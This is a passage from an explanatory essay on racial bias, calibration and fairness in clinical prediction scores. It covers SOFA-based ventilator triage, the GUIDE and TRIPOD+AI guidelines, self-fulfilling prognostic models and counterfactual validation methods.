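The shares in each tier, which are all that independence compares, showed almost no disparity. Miller and colleagues point out that an earlier study compared only these shares and reported no disparity. The death rates did differ, at least in the first two tiers. In the third tier the gap was in the opposite direction, and neither that gap nor the one in the fourth tier was statistically significant. When the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, the odds of death were 35% lower for Black patients in the first tier and 22% lower in the fourth.

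The paper's summary reports a much smaller figure, 2% lower odds of death for Black patients with equivalent scores. This figure is an interaction between race and score, so it measures how the gap changes with each extra point, not how large the gap is.

*Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) compared SOFA with LAPS2, a score that relies heavily on laboratory results, in 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. Of these patients, 24.4% were Black. LAPS2 ranked patients better, with a C statistic of 0.76 against 0.68, and was better calibrated, but both scores overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. Switching from SOFA to LAPS2 would therefore have reduced these errors but not eliminated them.

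Other intensive care scores have the same fault. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group in two US databases, most noticeably among Black and Hispanic patients. The C statistics showed no systematic pattern by ethnicity, so they would not have revealed this overprediction.

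None of Miller and colleagues' patients had COVID-19, the disease that prompted the plans. Two studies from Yale's hospitals partly fill this gap. In *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, which covered 2,320 patients, Black patients were more likely than White patients to score 6 or more, enough to lose first priority in the Pennsylvania system. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in hospital deaths. This is what we would expect if SOFA exaggerated their risk, although the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the death rates were equal.

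### How many patients would have lost their place

In Ashana and colleagues' simulation, 9.4% of all Black patients, or about 2,600 people, would have been wrongly denied the highest priority. These patients made up 82% of the Black patients in the lower tiers.

Miller and colleagues had to raise the SOFA cut-offs for Black patients by two points before those eligible for care had the same hospital-adjusted death rate as eligible White patients. They counted everyone whose priority rose as a result as wrongly deprioritised. Under the Pennsylvania tiers, that was 15.6% of Black patients in a severe shortage and 2.3% in a mild one. The 2.3% represents 379 of the 669 Black patients whom the plan would have turned away. In a severe shortage, New York's higher cut-off reduced the share to 9.0% and Maryland's to 6.5%.

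These counts probably overstate the error for patients near the cut-off. As in the invented statin example, the average risk of selected patients can differ between groups even when every score is right. A two-point shift would put a Black patient with a score of 7 ahead of a White patient with a score of 6, which saves lives only if the Black patient is less likely to die. In the second tier, which includes both patients, the unadjusted death rates were 10.9% for Black patients and 12.4% for White patients. That gap is equivalent to about half a SOFA point, judging by how quickly White patients' mortality rises from the second tier to the third. Adjusting for hospital might widen the gap, but is unlikely to widen it to two points.

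So the evidence that SOFA failed sufficiency is good, while the number of people it would have harmed is much less certain.

### Creatinine, age and the choice of repair

The kidney component is the most likely source of the racial miscalibration. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than White patients with equally good kidney function, which is why laboratories once adjusted kidney tests for race. In Miller and colleagues' data, the odds of death were 9% lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same kidney points. Ashana and colleagues found that leaving creatinine out of SOFA reduced the miscalibration.

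Chronic disease may contribute too. About 20% of the Black patients had a history of kidney disease, compared with 12% of the White patients. A patient whose creatinine was high enough for two points before the new illness might score 6 instead of 4 and lose first priority, even though the illness had not harmed their kidneys. But creatinine cannot fully explain the difference, and the pattern was reversed for platelets, where Black patients had 9% higher odds of death than White patients with the same points.

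Age probably matters at least as much. SOFA ignores it, and the Black patients were on average 7.7 years younger. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a study of 7,660 severely ill patients at 22 hospitals, estimated that each decade of life adds as much risk as 2.6 SOFA points. At that rate, 7.7 years corresponds to two points, the size of the shift Miller and colleagues needed. The match may be a coincidence, since the two studies had different patients. When Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis, the interaction between race and SOFA weakened but did not disappear. They suggest that chronic hardship might alter how the body responds to illness, but say their data cannot confirm this.

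They also argue that for triage, ensuring equity matters more than understanding causes. They are right about the urgency, but each suspected cause calls for a different fix. Separate cut-offs by race would make race an input, which raises the objections discussed in the previous section. Dropping creatinine avoids this but discards information about patients whose kidneys really are failing. Adding age improved calibration for Black, White and Hispanic patients, though disparities remained. It would also give older patients lower priority, and they could reasonably ask whether a more accurate score had treated them fairly.

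A correction that works at one hospital may also fail at another. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained models to predict in-hospital death at each of ten US hospitals and tested them at the others. The calibration slopes for minority patients and everyone else typically differed by 0.16, and the models performed worse for minority patients at some hospitals and better at others. Some of this is noise, because one hospital had only 74 minority patients and the researchers averaged the absolute size of the gaps. Even so, a correction estimated from national data would need to be checked locally.

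### Bias in the score, fairness in the decision

Suppose someone repaired SOFA so that a given score meant the same risk of death in every group. Whether rationing ventilators by it would then be fair depends partly on what "fair" describes.

*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) proposed separate words for the two problems. A panel of 14 experts in medicine, statistics, law, ethics and other fields agreed on 31 premises and recommendations about race in clinical prediction models, each supported by at least 75% of those voting. The panel uses "bias" for differences in a model's accuracy between groups, chiefly miscalibration, and reserves "fairness" for decisions, which are fair if they do not systematically favour one protected group over another. By these definitions, the SOFA studies found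 bias, and a score corrected for it could still lead to unfair decisions.

GUIDE also separates decisions by what the patient wants from the prediction. An estimate that is too high or too low can harm a man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy, so he wants the most accurate one. The panel calls such decisions non-polar. A patient waiting for an organ transplant wants a score that moves them up the list, so that decision is polar. The same score can inform both kinds of decision. A family deciding whether to continue intensive treatment needs an accurate estimate of the chance of survival, but in a shortage of ventilators they would want the lowest SOFA score possible. GUIDE acknowledges that non-polar decisions can become polar when resources run short.

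For non-polar decisions, GUIDE's advice is close to the medical tradition. It recommends that researchers report performance for each racial or ethnic group and judge it by calibration and the C statistic. The panel warns against relying on error rates at a cut-off, for the reason shown in the statin example. In the panel's simulation, a perfectly calibrated model had a sensitivity of 42% in one group and 78% in the other.

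When a model will be used for rationing, the panel wants developers to examine how using it would distribute the resource between groups, as well as its accuracy, because accurate prediction "does not ensure (or preclude) fair decisions". In the panel's view, an algorithm should neither worsen existing disparities nor ignore them, and race should be an input mainly when it helps to reduce them.

That last recommendation can conflict with sufficiency. SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk, so including race would have made the score more accurate and also improved their priority. If Black patients had instead died more often than White patients with the same score, including race would still have made it more accurate but would have lowered their priority. GUIDE's rule would then favour leaving race out and accepting the miscalibration. The panel acknowledges that no single definition of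 fairness has universal support, and recommends settling disagreements through a transparent process that involves the people affected and allows appeals.

### Ventilators and an accurate score

In this invented example, a hospital has 100 ventilators for 200 patients who need one. Anyone who doesn't get one will die. With a ventilator, moderately ill patients have an 80% chance of survival and severely ill patients a 40% chance. The patients belong to two groups of 100. In group 1, 75 patients are moderately ill, compared with 25 in group 2, and the rest are severely ill. Group 2 is sicker because its members had worse access to doctors and reached hospital later.

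The score gives each patient's true risk of death on a ventilator, 20% or 60%, so it is perfectly calibrated in both groups. The table compares three ways of using the ventilators.

| Rule | Ventilators, group 1 | Ventilators, group 2 | Survivors, group 1 | Survivors, group 2 | All survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk of death first | 75 | 25 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Half reserved for each group, lowest risk first within it | 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
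| Lottery (expected numbers) | 50 | 50 | 35 | 25 | 60 |

Ranking patients by the accurate score gives three quarters of the ventilators to group 1. Among people who would survive with a ventilator, 86% of those in group 1 get one, compared with 40% of those in group 2. Nancy Cole objected to this kind of gap in college admissions. Better prediction cannot close it, because the score is already accurate.

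The case for ranking is that it saves the most people. A ventilator is half as likely to save a life if it goes to a severely ill patient instead of a moderately ill one. Ranking also treats patients with the same risk identically whatever their group, a principle that Ladin and colleagues call "equal treatment for equal risk". People who did not know which group they would belong to would also have good reason to choose ranking, since it gives them a 40% chance of survival, compared with 35% under the reserve and 30% under the lottery.

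People who do know their group may see it differently. A member of group 2 has a 20% chance of survival under ranking and a 30% chance under the reserve. Poor access to care has already made these patients sicker, and under ranking that sickness becomes a reason to deny them treatment. Defenders of ranking can reply that the patients in group 1 did not cause this injustice, and that the reserve saves 10 more people in group 2 by letting 20 more die in group 1.

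Both arguments are strong, and the disagreement is about how many lives a more equal distribution is worth. Anyone who calls ranking fair *because* it saves the most lives assumes that the answer is none. The crisis plans were not based on that assumption, since Penn LDI describes them as having two goals, to save the most lives and to do so fairly. But the number of deaths is too important for any account of fairness to ignore, and a hospital that chose the reserve would owe the families of those 20 patients an explanation.

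To save the most lives, a score would also have to predict how much intensive care improves each patient's chance of survival. The example assumed that no one would survive without a ventilator. Real patients with low SOFA scores may survive without intensive care, so ranking by SOFA can give a bed to someone who would gain little from it.

Some measures help a disadvantaged group with few or no additional deaths. Miller and colleagues describe a vaccine distribution guideline that used the Social Vulnerability Index, a ranking of neighbourhoods by factors such as unemployment and disability, to break ties between people with equal priority. Suppose the hospital in the example had only 80 ventilators for its 100 moderately ill patients. A random choice among them would give about 20 to group 2. A tiebreaker could give that group 25, and 64 people would survive either way. The crisis plans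 would have produced many ties, since two thirds of patients fell into Pennsylvania's first tier. But a patient with a score of 0 is more likely to survive than one with a 5, so breaking ties within such a broad tier would save fewer lives than ranking patients by score.

Miller and colleagues also discuss reserves, which set aside resources for categories such as people from disadvantaged postcodes and rank patients only within each category. Because patients then compete only with others in their own category, miscalibration between categories does no harm, and the score only has to rank patients well within each one.

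For short-term survival, the example does not resemble real intensive care very closely. In Miller and colleagues' data, SOFA scores had almost the same distribution among Black and White patients, and correcting the score would have improved Black patients' priority. The conflict is easier to see in the rules on chronic illness. When Miller and colleagues added these to the Pennsylvania tiers, 9.6% of Black patients and 6.8% of White patients lost priority because of them. If chronic illness does shorten survival, the rules could be accurate and still penalise people for diseases that unequal living conditions and poor care had made more common.

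### What the reporting and appraisal guidelines ask

Journals and reviewers rely on checklists to make studies of prediction models complete and trustworthy. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 items that a report should cover, for both traditional statistical models and machine learning. Several concern groups. Researchers should:

- describe known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups
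- say whether they prepared the data and assessed the outcome in the same way for each group
- report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups
- report any recalibration for particular groups
- describe and justify any method they used to make the model fair.

Under the item on outcomes, researchers also explain why they chose that outcome, which gives them a chance to notice label bias. The list sets no standard that a model must meet. Collins and colleagues say that it is meant for guiding reporting, not judging quality, so a paper could comply in full while describing a score that is badly miscalibrated for one group.

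The checklist also defines fairness as a property of models that do not discriminate by attributes such as race, sex or age, whereas GUIDE applies the word to decisions. A report on the ventilator score could therefore show excellent calibration for both groups without mentioning that three quarters of the ventilators would go to one of them. GUIDE recommends assessing how a model distributes a resource, which would reveal the split.

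*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging the studies, with one part for how researchers developed a model and another for how they evaluated it. According to *Machine learning-based mortality risk prediction models*, a review that applied the tool to models for sepsis patients with kidney injury, *PROBAST+AI* includes new criteria on algorithmic bias and on how well the data represent patients. Reviewers answer 18 questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, and one unfavourable answer puts that part of the study at high risk of bias.

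"Bias" has another meaning here. A study is at risk of bias if flaws in its design or analysis could distort its results. A careful study that finds a score badly miscalibrated for Black patients has a low risk of bias in this sense, although the score is biased in GUIDE's sense. A rating of "low risk of bias" in a review is therefore not a finding about race.

Guidelines also depend on researchers following them. In October 2025, 18 months after TRIPOD+AI appeared, an international team published a revised score, SOFA-2, tested on more than three million admissions in nine countries. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, note that the team did not systematically compare demographic groups. They did so themselves, using data from 64,015 patients at a Boston hospital, after converting SOFA-2 points into a risk of death.

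Calibration was similar across the recorded racial and ethnic groups, which is encouraging after the results for the original score, but less so across ages. Among patients with a score of 10, 19.3% of those aged 18 to 44 died, compared with 24.5% of those aged 75 or over. The largest error by race was for the 14.3% of patients whose race was not recorded. Their odds of death were nearly twice what the score implied, and a study that excluded them would have missed this error.

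## When treatment or selection shapes the outcomes used for validation

Most of the SOFA studies counted deaths among patients in intensive care, so they could not show how many would have died without it. Validation in general has the same limit, because it compares predictions with recorded outcomes, and those depend on which patients doctors treated, tested and followed up. A score can therefore match the recorded outcomes in every group and still give the wrong risk for the decision a doctor faces.

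*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a pneumonia model from the 1990s that nearly caused harm in this way. Its developers hoped doctors could safely treat low-risk patients at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, which matched the records because hospitals had treated those patients intensively. Sending them home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

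### Predictions that help to bring about the outcome

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, study a simple version of this problem. Doctors have so far given a treatment to everyone or to no one. The doctors then adopt a model based on one yes-or-no patient feature and treat only people whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The model is harmful if some patients do worse than before. It is self-fulfilling if its C statistic stays the same or rises once doctors use it.

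In the paper's main example, which uses invented figures, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the best chance of living six months, as predicted by a model. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the new rule withholds treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

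| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Alive at six months when everyone had radiotherapy | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) |
| Predicted survival | 60% | 40% |
| Radiotherapy under the new rule (above 50%) | Yes | No |
| Alive at six months under the new rule | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) |

The rule causes 100 more deaths, yet the C statistic rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two kinds of patient has doubled. Hospital staff who monitored only the model's discrimination would think it had improved.

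Calibration does give a warning here, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survived. In fact, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records can stay calibrated in use only if adopting it made no difference to outcomes. For each kind of patient,

change in outcome rate = change in treatment rate × effect of treatment.

The score stays calibrated only if this product is zero for both kinds of patient, which means that for each kind, either the treatment stayed the same or it had no effect. The proof relies on the model having a single yes-or-no feature. When many kinds of patient share a score, the score could stay calibrated even if withdrawing a treatment killed some of them, as long as it saved equally many.

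A score can lose calibration whether its use helped or harmed patients. Suppose that, without statins, 1,000 people have a 20% risk of a heart attack or stroke and another 1,000 have a 5% risk. Doctors then give statins to the higher-risk group, which prevents 27.5% of that group's events, so 145 people have one instead of 200. The score now appears to overestimate this group's risk by more than a third, and the score's C statistic falls from 0.67 to 0.63. A hospital might abandon the score because it seems to have got worse, even though using it prevented 55 events.

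To interpret a change in the C statistic, one has to know what doctors did before and whom they treat now:

| Patients treated under the new rule | Earlier practice | If the C statistic rises | If the C statistic falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those predicted to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those predicted to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
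| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

These verdicts assume that earlier practice treated either every patient or none and that the mix of patients has not changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer them as a way to look for past harm, not to evaluate new models. They also note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI centres on predictive performance.

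Harm can also continue after the warning disappears. If the hospital recalibrates its radiotherapy model, the prediction for fast-growing tumours drops from 40% to 20%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but the rule still withholds the treatment that would have saved 100 people. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a similar cycle with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so these patients go without it and die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them would have received it.

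Some predictions don't change the outcome but still make it useless as evidence of whether they were correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls these "operative". For example, doctors might withdraw treatment from a patient they expect to die, when the patient would have died even with treatment. The prediction was correct, but the death is no evidence for it, because the patient would also have died if the treatment could have worked.

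### Two groups with an equal chance of benefit

If one group received poorer care in the past, an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that doctors who then reserve treatment for patients with good predictions will worsen the group's disadvantage. Their theorems do not compare social groups, so the following extension is only an illustration with invented numbers.

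A hospital has 2,000 patients in two groups and can treat 1,000 of them. In both groups, patients have a 60% chance of survival with treatment and 30% without it. In the past, group 1 received 800 of the treatments. The score predicts survival under that practice, using predictors that identify each patient's group. The hospital now treats everyone with a score above 50%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
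|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Treated in the past | 800 | 200 |
| Past survivors, and the score based on them | 540 (54%) | 360 (36%) |
| Treated once the hospital uses the score | 1,000 | 0 |
| Survivors once the hospital uses the score | 600 (60%) | 300 (30%) |
| Score after recalibration by group | 60% | 30% |

The original score was calibrated by group, but the difference it showed between the groups came entirely from unequal treatment. Using it saves 60 more people in group 1, but 60 more die in group 2. The total stays at 900 survivors, so the overall O:E ratio would still be 1.00, and the C statistic rises from 0.59 to 0.65. The ratios by group would be 1.11 and 0.83. If the hospital then recalibrated the score, it would again pass a check by group while directing every treatment to group 1.

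The care-management algorithm went wrong because cost was a poor measure of illness. Here the outcome is survival, which is what patients care about, and the records are correct. The score goes wrong because it predicts survival under past treatment, while the hospital needs to know how much each patient would gain from treatment now, which is 30 percentage points for everyone.

### When the best possible score passes

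Differences between groups can be hard to interpret even without feedback from treatment. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, to work out which fairness criteria the most accurate possible score would meet.

In half of the diagrams, the predictors cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease. In the other half, the outcome causes the predictors, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. In all of them, unmeasured factors that differ between groups, such as living conditions, link group membership to the other variables, but group membership is not itself a cause.

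The table shows when the best possible score is certain to satisfy each criterion. "No" means that it may fail.

| How the groups differ | Sufficiency, group not used | Sufficiency, group used | Separation, group not used | Separation, group used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors differ, but the same predictors mean the same risk (covariate shift) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Predictors are alike, but the same predictors mean different risks (outcome shift) | No | Yes | No | No |
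| Both of these differences | No | Yes | No | No |
| Disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both (label shift) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disease is equally common but looks different (presentation shift) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Disease differs in both frequency and appearance | No | Yes | No | No |

The label-shift row is the only one where the best score can be guaranteed to satisfy separation. Suppose that in two groups of equal size, a test is positive in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. Half of group 1 and a tenth of group 2 have the disease. If the score doesn't use group, the best score for a positive result is 79%. Separation holds because people with the disease are equally likely to get that score in either group, and the same is true of people without it. But sufficiency fails because 90% of group 1's positives have the disease, compared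 with 50% of group 2's. A score that used group would give positives 90% in group 1 and 50% in group 2, which would satisfy sufficiency but violate separation.

Whether a score needs to include group membership therefore depends on how the groups differ, not just on whether their outcome rates differ. The invented example of early-stage and late-stage colorectal cancer was an outcome shift.

### Why equal performance is a poor guide

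Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible score is not guaranteed to perform equally well across groups in any of the six situations. Accuracy, sensitivity and the C statistic depend on how scores and outcomes are distributed in each group, and unequal living conditions make those distributions differ. Representative data do not help, because they reproduce the differences. A gap between groups on these measures is therefore not necessarily a fault in the model, though auditors often treat it as one.

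They propose checking how much of a gap comes from the mix of patients. The analyst weights the whole population to resemble one group in some respect, such as its scores, then compares performance in the weighted population and in that group. In the invented statin example, false negative rates were 13% in group 1 and 50% in group 2, although every score was right. If we weight all the patients to match group 2's mix of scores, their false negative rate is also 50%, so the mix explains the whole gap. Matching on the score in this way tests sufficiency.

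The analyst can match on the predictors or the outcome instead, but each choice tests a different assumption about how the groups differ. Passing any of these tests doesn't prove that a model is good. Under covariate shift, a useless score that ignores group would show no gap after matching on the predictors. Matching on the score would also pass a calibrated but coarse score, like the redlining bank's.

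Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated data, with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing in each situation, and the results generally agreed with the theory. Adding group membership to the model improved its predictions except under covariate shift or when the other predictors already revealed the group. Net benefit improved too, but sensitivity often rose while specificity fell, or the reverse, so an auditor who checked only one of them could have mistaken an improvement for a decline.

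They also used Californian census records, which are not clinical data but include large groups. One task was to predict which of about 950,000 people earned more than $50,000, and the other was to predict which of about 729,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. For insurance, models without race and ethnicity violated sufficiency in nearly every group, and adding these predictors improved predictions for nearly every group. For income, there was evidence of a violation only in a small category that combined American Indians, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders. Adding race and ethnicity as a predictor did not correct it, but fitting a separate model for each group did. The miscalibration appeared minor in both tasks.

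### Patients missing from the records

So far the records have covered everyone the score is meant for. Often they do not. A biopsy result exists only for patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy, and a study that requires complete follow-up loses patients who moved away or died elsewhere. Pfohl and colleagues add this selection to their diagrams and ask whether a score that passes on the selected patients would pass in the full population. For the best possible score that uses group, the answers are:

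| What determines whether a patient is in the data | Sufficiency in the full population | Calibration by group in the full population |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors, group or both | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome only | Yes | No |
| Outcome together with predictors, group or both | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Selection by outcome multiplies the odds of the outcome by a fixed factor, which is the share of people with the outcome who enter the data divided by the share of people without it who do. In one of the simulations, 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of people without it entered the data, whatever their group. That doubles the odds, so a score of 20% in the data corresponds to a real risk of about 11% in both groups. A single conversion table would therefore correct the score for everyone.

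In another simulation, the data included 80% of people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of people with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second. Sufficiency held perfectly in the data but failed badly in the population, where a score of 20% corresponded to a real risk of 29% in the first group and 44% in the second.

Selection that depends on outcome and predictors can have the same effect even if group membership doesn't directly affect who is selected. Suppose a registry loses many diabetic patients who have heart attacks but few non-diabetic patients who do. A score of 20% will then understate risk more for patients with diabetes. If patients in one group mostly reach 20% because of diabetes and patients in another mostly because of age, the same score will correspond to different risks in the two groups.

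Data alone can't reveal whether selection depended on the outcome, because the people who would expose the error are missing, so an analyst needs outside information about them. The PREVENT validations excluded many patients who lacked a blood test. If doctors ordered tests based on age and other recorded predictors, the exclusions may have distorted the results by group only slightly. If doctors instead tested patients who looked unwell in ways the records don't capture, selection also depended on the outcome.

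### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Medical researchers usually handle treatment in one of three ways, and van Geloven and colleagues show how each can mislead:

- **Treatment as a predictor.** A heart-risk model from New Zealand gives one woman an 11% risk if she takes blood pressure drugs and 8% if she does not. Stopping the drugs would not lower her risk. Doctors had prescribed them to people who were already more likely to fall ill.
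- **Only patients with one treatment status.** A review of 58 studies of survival on ECMO found that all of them included only patients who had received it. Eleven of the studies aimed to help doctors decide whom to put on it.
- **No account of treatment.** QRISK3, a successor to the British QRISK2 score, ignores statins that patients started after their risk was measured. Someone may have a low score because similar patients later took a statin, and doctors may then decide that this person does not need one.

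Later treatment can also make a score seem to fail sufficiency when it doesn't. Suppose two groups contain patients whose risk without statins is 10%, and a score correctly predicts this. If 60% of these patients in one group and 20% in the other start taking statins immediately, their observed risks will be about 8.4% and 9.5%. Recalibrating the score to those rates would lower it more for the group with more statin use, and could put patients below the threshold for receiving the statins that reduced their risk.

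The alternative is to predict what would happen under a stated treatment, such as never taking a statin. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, explain how to validate such a prediction when real patients followed many different courses:

1. Choose the treatment strategy that the prediction assumes.
2. Stop following each patient at the moment they depart from it.
3. Give the remaining patients more weight if people like them usually departed, so that together they represent everyone.
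4. Compare the predictions with the weighted outcomes.

For instance, if four in five similar patients started the drug, the one who did not counts five times. Without this weighting, comparing predictions with the outcomes of patients who followed the strategy gave misleading results in simulations, because those patients differed from the rest.

They applied the method to 43,190 Americans waiting for a liver. The average predicted risk of dying or becoming too ill for the waiting list within three years was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The ratio of observed to expected risk was 0.98 without a transplant and 1.06 with one, so average calibration was good in both cases. The C statistic was 0.75 without a transplant but only 0.56 with one, so the model was poor at predicting which recipients would do best. Repeating the calculation within each racial group would test sufficiency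 for the two risks that matter when a liver becomes available.

### Counterfactual outcomes in fairness research

Machine learning researchers reached a similar method through potential outcomes. In this notation, Y⁰ is the outcome a person would have without the treatment, whether or not they received it. Calibration by group then becomes

P(Y⁰ = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r.

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, applied this idea to more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. Staff wanted to know which children would be reported again within six months if nobody investigated. But an investigation can reduce that risk, and the records show the outcome without one only for families that staff did not investigate. The researchers estimated Y⁰ for each case as

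s₀(X) + (1 − T)/(1 − π(X)) × (Y − s₀(X)).

Here s₀(X) is the predicted risk without an investigation, T is 1 if staff investigated, and π(X) is the chance that they would investigate such a case. For investigated cases, the estimate is the prediction. For the others, the second term adds the prediction's error, weighted so that these cases also represent similar ones that staff investigated. The method is "doubly robust", meaning that its averages are right if either s₀ or π is right.

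A model that predicted families' risk if they were not investigated looked miscalibrated by race when tested against recorded outcomes, because staff investigated Black families more often, which lowered their recorded risk. When tested against the estimated outcomes without an investigation (Y⁰), the model was well calibrated for both Black and white families, and the conventional model underestimated risk for both.

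Nobody can observe Y⁰ for investigated families, so Coston and colleagues also looked at children whom social workers later removed from their homes. If each model flagged the highest-scoring half of cases for investigation, the new model would flag 73% of these children and the conventional model a little over half. This supports the new model if removal decisions are a reasonable guide to danger.

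Other researchers use "counterfactual" for a change in the person's group instead of their treatment. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, ask whether a patient's prediction would differ if they belonged to another group. Answering that requires a causal model that data cannot test. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) objects that it would be wrong to decide whether to investigate based on the danger a child would face if they had always been of another race, because the child needs protection from the danger they are in.

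### What these methods assume

The medical and machine learning versions suit different data. Keogh and van Geloven's handles treatments that start months later and patients who drop out of follow-up, while Coston and colleagues' deals with a single decision at the outset. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) notes that such methods can also evaluate scores that already exist, so a hospital need not build a new one. All of them rest on the same three assumptions:

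- **Consistency.** A person who went untreated had the outcome they would have had under a policy of no treatment, and other people's treatment did not affect it.
- **Exchangeability.** The records include everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome.
- **Positivity.** Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving the treatment option in question.

Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to defend, because no one can test it with the records used for the adjustment. It may also hold for one group and not another. If doctors wrote fuller notes about one group, the adjustment would work better for that group, and a difference in calibration could reflect the notes rather than the score.

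Positivity fails once a hospital follows a score strictly. In the two-group example, nobody in group 2 gets the treatment after the hospital adopts the score, so reweighting the new records cannot show that 60% of that group would survive with it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. That works only if such patients exist and are not too unusual.

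Pfohl and colleagues' weighting is designed to adjust for differences in the mix of patients. It uses the recorded outcomes unchanged, so it would not have exposed the unequal treatment in that example either.

### Randomising the use of a score

A trial can avoid most of these assumptions by testing what happens when doctors use the score. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which hospitals or teams have access to the score, then compare their patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best evidence that a model is safe to use. Such a trial would have shown that the radiotherapy rule was harmful, because more patients would have died in the hospitals that followed it, regardless of the C statistic.

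Such trials are expensive and can take years, and practice may change before they finish. Balcarcel and colleagues add that results from some hospitals may not apply to others, and conclude that trials are impractical for models that developers update continually. The trials also need enough hospitals for randomisation to balance out their differences, and doctors without access to the scores must not learn them from colleagues.

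Researchers can also miss harm to one group in a trial if they don't examine each group separately. In the two-group example, 900 patients survive with or without the score, so a trial that reported only total deaths would show no effect. To detect the fall in group 2's survival from 36% to 30% with 80% power, researchers would need about 960 group 2 patients in each arm, and more to allow for differences between hospitals. If group 2 were a tenth of all patients, the trial would need at least 9,600 patients in each arm.
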